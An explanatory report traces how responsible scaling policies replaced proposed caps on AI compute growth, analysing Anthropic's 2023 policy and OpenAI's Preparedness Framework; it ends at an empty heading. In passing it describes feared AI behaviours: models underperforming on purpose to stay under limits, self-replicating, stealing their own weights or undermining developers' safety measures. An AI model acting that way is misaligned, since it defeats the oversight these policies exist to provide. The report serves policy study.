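# How responsible scaling policies took the place of limits on AI compute growth

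## What is a cap on compute growth, and who had proposed one by mid-2023?

A cap on compute growth, or growth cap, limits how much the computation used to train the most advanced AI models may increase each year. In early 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the leading developers might one day agree to a limit of this kind. From September 2023 AI companies instead wrote responsible scaling policies, which are a company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or a pause. A growth cap restricts a developer even if its models are harmless, whereas a responsible scaling policy lets it increase compute at any speed until a test finds a dangerous capability. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the policies displaced growth caps, but by late 2026 several developers had weakened their promises to pause, and limits on pace were again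 under discussion.

### Training compute and why it grows

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, to fit a body of data. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from the speed of the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second. In its example, Nvidia's A100 processor performs 312 trillion operations a second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ten thousand running at full speed for the same week would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴. A developer can reach the same total with a few chips over a long time or many chips over a short one.

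The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, defined as the five largest at any time, has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of 4x to 6x. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single A100 GPU would need about 50,000 years to do that much computation.

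Developers pay for this because the returns are unusually regular. Researchers have found correlations, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, the error it makes on the task it trains on. More compute brings lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability, though the second link is looser and Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company learned the value of scaling around 2017, after it had worked in several projects. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned on, believing that was the only way to stay at the frontier of research. A developer that believes this won't slow down by itself, which is why every version of the cap in this report involves an agreement.

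### Effective compute

Raw operations are only part of the account, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of fewer of them. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods: roughly, the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability without them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) has the standard estimate, which is that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. That works out at a gain of 2.83x a year. On this figure, a developer that multiplies its raw compute by 4 in a year multiplies its effective compute by about 11. (Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, later used effective compute to decide when to test its models.)

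*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a lower estimate for the same period, about 2.1x a year, and attributes 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer has. These changes are the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers behind today's language models, and a rebalancing of model size against the amount of training data. If this is right, much of the progress in algorithms depends on having more compute, and a limit on raw compute would slow that progress too. The 88% comes from extrapolation, so it deserves some caution, but Pachocki also writes that algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute".

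### What a cap would do

Under a cap of 3x a year, a developer that trained with 1 unit of compute this year could use up to 3 units next year and 9 the year after. The limit after *t* years is 3ᵗ units. Because the limit keeps rising, a growth cap delays larger models but doesn't permanently ban any size. In five years, the developer would reach 3,125 units at Epoch's rate of 5x a year, but at most 243 under the cap. Growth that takes ten years at 5x a year would take between 14 and 15 years at 3x.

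A great deal hangs on whether the cap counts raw or effective compute. Suppose methods improve by 2.83x a year. If the 3x applies to raw compute, effective compute can still grow about 8.5x a year. If the 3x applies to effective compute, better methods eat nearly the whole allowance, and the developer may add only about 6% a year in actual operations. With the lower estimate of 2.1x it may add 43%. (This arithmetic treats methods and compute as independent, which is what the 2025 estimate puts in doubt.)

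### The first proposals, February to May 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which set out its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It argued for a gradual transition because institutions need time to adapt and a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. OpenAI mentioned growth in compute once, writing that "at some point" it may become important for "the most advanced efforts" to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute ...". The next sentence called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or judge a model safe to release, an idea that responsible scaling policies later developed. OpenAI did not present the cap and the standards as alternatives.

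Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within weeks in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He welcomed the statement but was suspicious of its timing. He compared it to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and asked for firmer triggers, fixed in advance so that nobody could change them later. He also considered two arguments a company might sincerely have for growing now and slowing down later, but believed neither. One was that safety researchers learn more from strong models than weak ones, so a developer with a lead over its rivals should save it until late. The other was that if researchers use up the easy gains in method early, any later jump will need huge amounts of hardware, which are slow to assemble and hard to hide. He thought OpenAI had no lead to save, since rivals had matched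 its models within months, and the safety researchers he talked to already had plenty to do with existing systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, quoted OpenAI's sentence and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It then called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, rather than a cap on compute growth.

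The first of these proposals to include a number came eight days later, in a forum post. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that humanity hold growth in the compute used for training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months, at a time when the actual rate was about 0.5 orders of magnitude, a little over 3x. Cleo Nardo credited the figure to the researcher Jaime Sevilla and started the count at 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022, a date already past, so that nobody could get a looser limit by dragging out negotiations. Nardo assumed that GPT-4 had used 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which on this schedule OpenAI could not have released until March 2029. Grok 4 used about eighty times the 2026 ceiling of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nardo also wanted the cap to account for better methods, so an innovation that halved the compute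 needed for a given score would double the model's official footprint. That makes it a cap on something close to effective compute.

Nardo deliberately left out enforcement, intending the number to work like the 2°C target in climate policy, as a goal people could rally around before agreeing on how to meet it. Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Another preferred a moratorium until researchers understand the systems better, because a fixed yearly increase isn't tied to what they have learned.

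The longest-lasting objection concerned compute overhang, the gap that opens when chips accumulate while training runs stay small. Anyone who then breaks the cap can leap ahead suddenly. Nardo had compared the 1.58x target with Moore's law (a doubling of transistors per chip every two years) and found it fast enough to keep up. But companies also buy more chips, and by Epoch's count the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. At that rate, the overhang would widen every year under a 1.58x cap but not under a 3x cap.

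OpenAI returned to the subject on 22 May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, in which three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, discussed systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or the developers "could collectively agree", with the backing of a new organisation, to limit growth in frontier AI capability to "a certain rate per year". The new organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and would have authority over any effort above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The three leaders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this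 workable, and that companies could start on parts of it voluntarily.

The February statement suggests limiting growth in the compute used to train models, while the May statement suggests limiting growth in their capability. Both limits depend on collective agreement, and OpenAI did not offer to slow down alone. Neither statement gives a number, a date or a method of enforcement. The May statement comes closer to a method of enforcement because it includes an inspectorate, but it never explains how the inspectors would measure a year's growth in capability or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit. "Proposed a cap" is therefore a generous description, since OpenAI raised the idea twice but only as a possibility.

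### Speed, size and capability

Limits on AI development take three forms, which the debates of 2023 often failed to distinguish. A limit on speed, such as a growth cap, sets how much bigger the next model may be than the last, so the permitted size depends on the year. A limit on absolute size stays fixed, and a developer could reach it as fast as it liked. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for halting development beyond a certain scale, uses 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model as its example. A limit on capability applies however much compute a model uses. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. The prohibition would cover even a system trained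 with little compute. OpenAI's idea from May 2023 combines the first and third forms, because it would limit how fast capability grows.

According to Heim and Koessler, a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, calculating it costs little, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. A regulator could therefore have checked the February limit in advance. Capability has no comparable unit, and developers find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested measuring capability with a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and warned that companies might make their models underperform on purpose to stay under a limit.

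Compute, however, is only a proxy for what people worry about, and it becomes a worse one each year as methods improve. Post-training, the further work on a model after the main training run, also makes it less reliable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would, although when they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the operations. (Developers have since scaled up the training of reasoning models, so that figure is no longer a safe guide.) A cap on compute would miss most of this improvement, which a cap on capability would in principle catch if people could agree on how to measure capability. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look, and letting capability tests help decide which safeguards those models require.

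## How did Anthropic's 2023 policy tie training to dangerous capabilities?

Anthropic had already written a rule like the one Heim and Koessler recommend. In September 2023 it promised to test its models each time their effective compute grew by a fixed factor, and to stop training if a test showed a dangerous capability that its safeguards couldn't yet handle.

### The ARC Evals proposal

Anthropic took the idea from the evaluation group METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023 and was part of the Alignment Research Center when it developed the proposal. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general account, but credited METR with originating the framework. METR credited much of the framework's content and design to the researcher Paul Christiano.

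In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a responsible scaling policy specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up AI systems until those protections improve. METR counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as "scaling", as well as larger training runs, so a developer could reach its own limits without adding any compute.

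METR thought a good policy needed five parts:

- **Limits:** the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be.
- **Protections:** the measures a developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** what the developer does if a model goes past the limits and it can't improve its protections quickly, including whether it is prepared to pause.
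- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments, and how it avoids changing them in a rushed or opaque way.

One of METR's examples concerns bioweapons. Some biologists had argued that large language models might remove obstacles that held back earlier bioweapons programmes, for instance by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A developer whose tests found this ability would need to be confident that no user could get the model to help with a weapon before deploying it, even inside the company. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Until it had that security, it should guard the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with the ability.

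The other example is what METR called autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR also asked for very good information security here, because the model itself might carry out the theft. If the ability emerged before the security was ready, the developer might confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both. For a model that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of such a model, METR thought adequate protection might require advances in basic science. A policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

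METR hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on responsible scaling policies. Those who wanted a moratorium would get a halt if tests found dangerous capabilities, and those who thought it too early to worry would see development continue until then. This would work only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", as METR put it, and it admitted that it might be impossible to build tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also saw company policies as practice for regulation. In October 2023, after readers complained, it edited its post to make clear that the policies were no substitute for regulation.

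### The AI Safety Levels

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), delivered at the British government's summit, Anthropic's chief executive explained why the policy tied its rule to capabilities, even though compute is much easier to measure. He said that models' general improvement was predictable because it followed the amount of available compute, which was growing 8x a year, but that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a specific skill, such as the ability to help construct a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous power. On this view, no compute figure set in advance would mark the point at which models became dangerous, so a developer has to keep checking what its models can do.

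Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2023, concerns catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The company defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic expected such a catastrophe to come from deliberate misuse or from a model acting autonomously against its designers' intentions.

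It sorted models by AI Safety Level, or ASL, a scheme it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level matches a set of capabilities with a set of safeguards, and the safeguards accumulate from one level to the next. (Anthropic used "ASL-3" both for the safeguards and, informally, for a model that needs them.)

An ASL-1 model plainly poses no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's examples were a 2018 language model and a program that only plays chess. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous capability but isn't useful enough to a malicious user to raise the risk much. For instance, it might supply information about bioweapons that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to help in practice. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at this level and thought the other frontier models of the time probably belonged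 there too. The ASL-2 safeguards were largely measures Anthropic already took or had promised the White House in July 2023, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting weights against opportunistic thieves.

ASL-3 was the first level that could force a halt. A model reached it if access to the model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself in a laboratory setting. Anthropic deliberately left other companies' models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which a rival's dangerous model would make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

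A model also counted as ASL-3 if further training could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic included this rule because someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests for less than that. It therefore classified models by their capabilities, whether or not the public version would refuse to use them. The policy also applied at every stage of training, so a model could trigger the safeguards before it was finished.

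Anthropic published a numerical test for self-replication. Its engineers would give the model tasks that would take a competent human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours, such as writing a simple computer worm or secretly planting a flaw in an open-source language model. The model would get ten tries at each task, with a computing budget of about $1,000 per try, and would pass the task if it succeeded at least once. Passing at least half of the tasks would trigger a warning. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, so three passes would have been enough.

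The policy was unclear about whether that score marked the danger itself or an early warning of it. The main text defined ASL-3 autonomy as a 50% success rate on the tasks in the appendix, but the appendix called the same 50% a conservative figure that allowed for a safety margin. Readers argued about this under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 version. Its writer had accused Anthropic of passing off the threshold as a mere warning line, but withdrew the charge after another reader worked through the text and concluded that the threshold was 50% on the whole class of such tasks, of which the five were a sample. On that reading, Anthropic did not change its story, but the five tasks are an unreliable warning. If they were drawn at random, a model that could do exactly half of the class would pass two or fewer of the five half the time, and so fall below the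 threshold.

The test for misuse had no numerical threshold. Anthropic was still working with biosecurity experts to decide which attacks to worry about, which abilities would make them substantially more likely, and which measurable results would be warning signs. It stressed that there was disagreement about every step.

Anthropic split its ASL-3 safeguards into two sets because it distinguished the risk of possessing a model from the risk of letting people use it. Containment measures had to be in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. These were mostly security measures, meant to make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and to prevent states from doing so without significant expense. Anthropic also promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used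 the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The model had to withstand red-teaming, in which world-class experts would spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from it. The company would also monitor use automatically and keep records for at least 30 days.

The standard for deployment was strict because an ASL-3 model has dangerous knowledge by definition, which the deployed version must never reveal, even to experts. Amodei thought this would require research breakthroughs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later described the 2023 policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

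Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined. Its early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks, or might be able to survive and copy itself in the real world unless humans made a focused effort to stop it. Keeping it safe might require better security than the strongest technology companies have, along with an affirmative case that the model would not try to undermine its developers' safety measures.

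Anthropic promised to define each level before it trained models of the level below. It would write the ASL-4 definition and tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and those for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model. In practice this meant that a company with an ASL-2 model whose ASL-3 alarm went off couldn't continue until it had worked out what to look for next. The company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it", and said that any levels it wrote down now would almost certainly not last. The promise limited the improvisation to one level at a time, but it also meant that nobody in 2023 could read in the policy what would stop development at ASL-4. (Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels.)

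### What Anthropic promised to do when a test raised the alarm

If tests found warning signs of dangerous capabilities and the containment measures for the next level were already in place, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. A company that prepared early enough would never have to pause. Anthropic presented this as a virtue when it announced the policy, arguing that the system gave it a direct incentive to solve safety problems because solving them would "unlock further scaling". It hoped that rivals would adopt similar rules and compete to solve such problems.

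If the measures weren't ready, the company would pause training and analyse the model. Version 1.0 listed four cases for what would happen next, depending on the findings.

In the first case (2a), the test proved too cautious, and the model was not close to posing the next level's risks. Anthropic would then write new tests, put them through its formal procedure for changing the policy, and resume training. In the second case (2b), the model was close to the next level, and training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

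In the third case (2c), the model had already passed into the next level during training, which the schedule of tests was supposed to prevent. Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene people including the chief executive and the head of information security to decide whether the danger was great enough to delete the weights. It would then investigate and amend the policy, perhaps by testing more often. The company committed only to considering deletion, which would destroy the product of a very expensive training run.

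The fourth (2d) concerned a model already on sale that proved more capable than its tests had suggested. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic expected to withdraw models rarely, because the tests were meant to detect warning signs well before a model became dangerous.

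How much the policy constrained Anthropic depended mostly on the choice between 2a and 2b. New tests do produce false alarms, and it would be foolish to halt a company indefinitely because of one bad test. But after an alarm, Anthropic would first decide for itself whether the alarm was mistaken, even though one answer would let it resume training and the other might delay it by months. For autonomy, a sceptic could at least compare the model's score with the published 50%. For bioweapons, Anthropic had published no figure, so outsiders would have had to trust its judgement about whether the model was close to danger.

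### How often the tests came, and how much room they left

Developers can't test a model continuously, because serious tests take a long time and may require fine-tuning first. A model could therefore become dangerous between tests. Anthropic responded by limiting the gap between tests and designing them to give early warning. It would test for the next level's capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools that need little new compute. It aimed for a 6x safety buffer, meaning that a test should give a warning when the model had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

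Anthropic would estimate effective compute from measures of capability, such as a model's loss on data it hadn't trained on. Better algorithms would therefore lead to earlier testing, as extra chips would.

If a test raises the alarm at an effective compute of A, the danger level is 6A. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just short of A. That test raises no alarm, and the next one isn't due until effective compute has quadrupled to about 4A. The second test does raise the alarm, when the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). A 4x buffer would have left no margin, so Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests.

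How long that margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, it takes 12 × ln *f* ÷ ln *g* months to grow by a factor of *f*. The table applies this formula to four growth rates, counting only the tests that the 4x rule requires.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Months from A to 4A | Months from 4A to 6A |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15.1 | 4.4 |
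| 10x | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 35x | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 100x | 3.6 | 1.1 |

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 35x, which is Anthropic's rough estimate of the average pace between 2018 and 2024. It is the product of 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for better algorithms and 3x for post-training. Leaving out post-training, for which Anthropic had only an informal estimate, gives about 12x, so the 10x row is on the low side. The 100x row shows what happens if progress at 10x a year doubles its pace, since two years of growth at 10x make 100x. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses nearly the same figures to illustrate a doubling, from 9x a year to 81x.

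In every row the model is tested at the same two points, A and 4A, and has the same factor of 1.5 left at the end; only the dates differ. The schedule limits how large a step a developer may take between tests, but not how fast. Under the 4x rule, a company may double its pace as long as it tests twice as often. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that by November 2026 the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had replaced version 1.0 by then, but the original schedule would also have permitted the acceleration.

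The row for 3x shows the effect a growth cap would have had. If Anthropic could only triple its effective compute each year, going from just short of A to 4A would take about 15 months, and reaching the danger level would take more than four months after that. Safeguards take calendar time to build, and Anthropic expected the security for ASL-4 to need several years of planning. A cap gives everybody some of that time in advance, whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous. Under Anthropic's policy, the company gets the time by pausing after an alarm, which avoids unnecessary delay but relies on the company to stop. A developer could have adopted both rules.

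The three-monthly tests widen this margin, though less than one might expect. At 10x a year, effective compute grows only about 1.8x in three months, so a test would be due long before the 4x rule required one. The model that had just missed the alarm at A would face its next test at 1.8A, with a margin of 3.4x, or about six months. At 100x a year, the next test would come at about 3.2A and leave a margin of under two months. With steady growth, the 4x rule triggers tests first only above 256x a year, which is 4x growth in each of four quarters.

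But growth isn't steady, because compute arrives in large training runs. Suppose that the last model Anthropic tested stood just short of A, and that its successor will use 16 times as much effective compute, at a constant rate over 100 days. If the company tests only every three months, the run may reach about 14A without a test. The 4x rule requires one on day 25, when the run reaches 4A. The run would reach 6A about twelve days later, whereas the same margin would last two months at the average yearly growth rate. Anthropic said it had sized the buffer so that training could continue safely during the tests. But if the results didn't arrive within those twelve days, the company would have to pause training until they did.

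This arithmetic assumes that the buffer really was 6x, which Anthropic had no way to measure. Measuring it would have required knowing the dangerous level, and the company was running tests because it didn't know that. If the true buffer for some capability were 3x, a model that just missed the alarm at A could be dangerous at 3A, before the 4x rule called for another test. The post-training gains of 5x to 20x that Heim and Koessler cite would use up most or all of even a 6x buffer. Anthropic responded by testing models with the best techniques it knew of, so that only techniques discovered later would reduce the buffer. That helps, but someone who steals the weights can apply those later techniques to them.

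The three-month testing interval was also awkward in practice. The commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* include someone who works on testing at Anthropic, and one comment mentions a round of tests that ran three days late. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than well. It also dropped the 6x figure because the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer.

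### Paying for a pause, and changing the rules

A promise to stop training is worth little if stopping would bankrupt the company, so Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances in a way that could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, its staff would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had, which had passed their tests. That continued access makes a pause much less expensive, because a company in Anthropic's position would keep earning money from its current products and would mainly lose ground to rivals while its next model waited. But Anthropic did not specify how long a pause it could afford or how much money it would set aside, so outsiders had little to check.

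Anthropic described the policy's security and red-teaming requirements for ASL-3 as "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two. Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. He also said that teams such as security and red-teaming had needed to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models. If the teams missed the policy's deadlines, the company might be unable to continue training or to ship products on time, so he wanted the requirements to be part of its ordinary planning.

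A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would make sure that Anthropic kept its commitments. The officer would report each quarter to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei described as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust would also receive the test results. Before training ASL-3 models, Anthropic would set up a way for employees to report breaches anonymously.

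Under version 1.0, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consultation with the Trust, but the Trust's consent was not required. Anthropic also had to publish changes before they took effect. It expected most to be small, such as a new level or a better test, but allowed for a substantial loosening in an "extreme emergency". The same procedure applied to new tests written after a false alarm, so on paper the company's managers could not replace an inconvenient test and resume training without the board's approval.

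## How did OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply the same idea?

OpenAI published its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months later, on 18 December. It had announced in October, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, that it was working on one. In the framework, OpenAI credited other organisations with publishing responsible scaling policies, linked to METR's account of them, and encouraged the rest of the industry to take similar steps. Both companies' policies were based on METR's idea, and OpenAI's differed from Anthropic's mainly in how it scored the danger and who had the final say.

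### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act by itself, gather resources and do AI research. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, whereas Anthropic gave a model one overall safety level. A rise in any one of OpenAI's four ratings was enough to trigger the rules. The upper two levels matter most because they can hold back a release or stop development.

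| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without human help, finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or invents and carries out new attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal |
| CBRN | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets someone with basic training create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole production process when connected to equipment |
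| Persuasion | Matches the persuasive power of "a country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended, new machine-learning work on a real codebase that amounts to a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the world with minimal instruction, steals its own weights despite current security, or does AI research entirely by itself |

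A model that helps existing experts create a known biological or chemical threat scores only "medium", below "high", and OpenAI could release it without adding any safeguards. The company reasoned that such experts already know a great deal and have reputations to protect. A model has to be extraordinarily capable to count as "critical" in cybersecurity. The company noted that a model at that level could lead to attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure and on military and industrial systems, which is a reason to stop some way short of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework had exceeded his expectations, but he thought the critical thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy were too high.

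Outsiders could not have worked out exactly when a model crossed one of these thresholds. OpenAI planned to keep an up-to-date scorecard for its models, but the one it published was a template with letters in place of results. In a sample biology test, for instance, highly trained professionals would write instructions for developing a biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. A model would stay at "low" if the AI gave them no improvement, shown as "X% vs X%". OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. A forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, fairly objects that the company claimed to be adopting a framework in which every test was still an illustration. Anthropic had at least published a pass mark for autonomy.

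### Scores before and after safeguards

OpenAI would score each model twice in every category. The score before mitigation ("mitigations" is its word for safeguards) describes the model at its most dangerous. Testers use the best prompts they know, and versions of the model that they have fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safeguards in place. They then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards, again looking for the worst case, to get the score after mitigation. Three rules use these scores:

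- If a model reaches "high" before mitigation in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must by then have hardened its security so that nobody can get round the safeguards by stealing the model.
- OpenAI may release a model only if it scores "medium" or below after mitigation.
- OpenAI may develop a model further only if it scores "high" or below after mitigation.

In one of the framework's two example scenarios, a newly trained model scores "high" in persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release, protects the weights from likely thieves such as foreign disinformation groups, and adds safeguards until the score after mitigation is "medium". Development can continue throughout, because only a "critical" score would stop it.

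The limits on release and development depended on the score after mitigation, so no capability ruled out a release by itself. OpenAI could sell a model that could explain how to make a new pathogen if safeguards reliably kept that information from users, and it said that limiting access to trusted parties might be an effective safeguard. Anthropic treated sales in much the same way, but it also applied its deployment safeguards to use by its own staff. OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so if a model remained "high" after mitigation, the company couldn't sell it but its researchers could keep using it under tighter security.

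It is less clear how safeguards lower the score of a model still in training, which has no user requests to refuse. The relevant safeguards are presumably containment measures, which OpenAI, like Anthropic, listed separately from deployment safeguards. For a model that reached "critical" before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't begin tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly instructed to, but it did not describe what evidence would be enough.

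OpenAI also exempted "safety-enhancing development" from any halt. Some exemption is necessary, since a company ends a halt by doing safety work, but it is difficult to decide which work should qualify. Ten months earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had called talking about safety and capabilities separately "a false dichotomy" because the two often advance together. A company that believes this could describe a good deal of ordinary training as safety work.

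### Frequent tests and forecasts

OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute rose by more than 2x, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. At a steady growth rate of 10x a year, effective compute doubles in about 3.6 months, half the time it takes to reach Anthropic's 4x threshold. In the earlier example of a 100-day run that ends at 16 times the last model's effective compute, OpenAI's rule requires tests around days 13, 25, 50 and 100, while Anthropic's requires them on days 25 and 100.

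Anthropic combined its testing interval with a 6x safety buffer, but OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer. If a test is set to trigger only at the dangerous level itself, then by the next test, a model that narrowly missed that level could have nearly twice the effective compute needed to reach it. OpenAI relied on forecasts to close this gap, and all three of its rules take effect if the company reaches a level or expects to reach it. Anthropic had also promised to forecast its models' capabilities before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board, and it stressed that the forecasts were "not hard commitments". OpenAI's forecasts could stop work on a model before it had done anything alarming.

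How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone can make such forecasts, and Amodei had said that nobody could. OpenAI was attempting the slightly easier task of measuring a skill in existing models and projecting it a few months ahead, but this would still fail if a skill appeared abruptly.

### Six months from "critical"

In the framework's other example scenario, a forecast leads OpenAI to halt a training run. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, discovers a much more effective prompting technique. It updates its estimates of how the company's models improve with scale, and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. Because the danger is severe and developing quickly, the team asks for a fast-track review. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, and the chief executive agree with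 the evidence.

OpenAI then stops training and developing that model until it has safeguards that will keep the score after mitigation at "high" or below. It also strengthens its security against everyone who would now have a reason to steal the model. The advisory group consults other teams and proposes a set of safeguards, which the chief executive approves and the board does not overrule. The Preparedness team keeps testing the model every month, with and without its safeguards, and concludes that they are sufficient. An outside auditor confirms this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI resumes the development that would take the model to "critical" only after all these steps.

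The company in this story has no more compute after the discovery than it had before. The run stops because the company's staff have learned to get more out of its models.

The scenario is stricter than the rule it illustrates. The rule commits OpenAI to having sufficient safeguards "by the time we reach that risk level". Taken literally, this would let the company train for most of the six months while its engineers built the safeguards alongside. In the scenario, training stops as soon as the chief executive accepts the forecast. An executive who wanted to continue could cite the rule, and a colleague who wanted to stop could cite the scenario. Mowshowitz observed that the framework relies on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics, and this is one of the places where they would have to. (OpenAI first placed a model at "critical" in September 2026, under a later version of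 the framework, and the category was again cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.)

### Who decides

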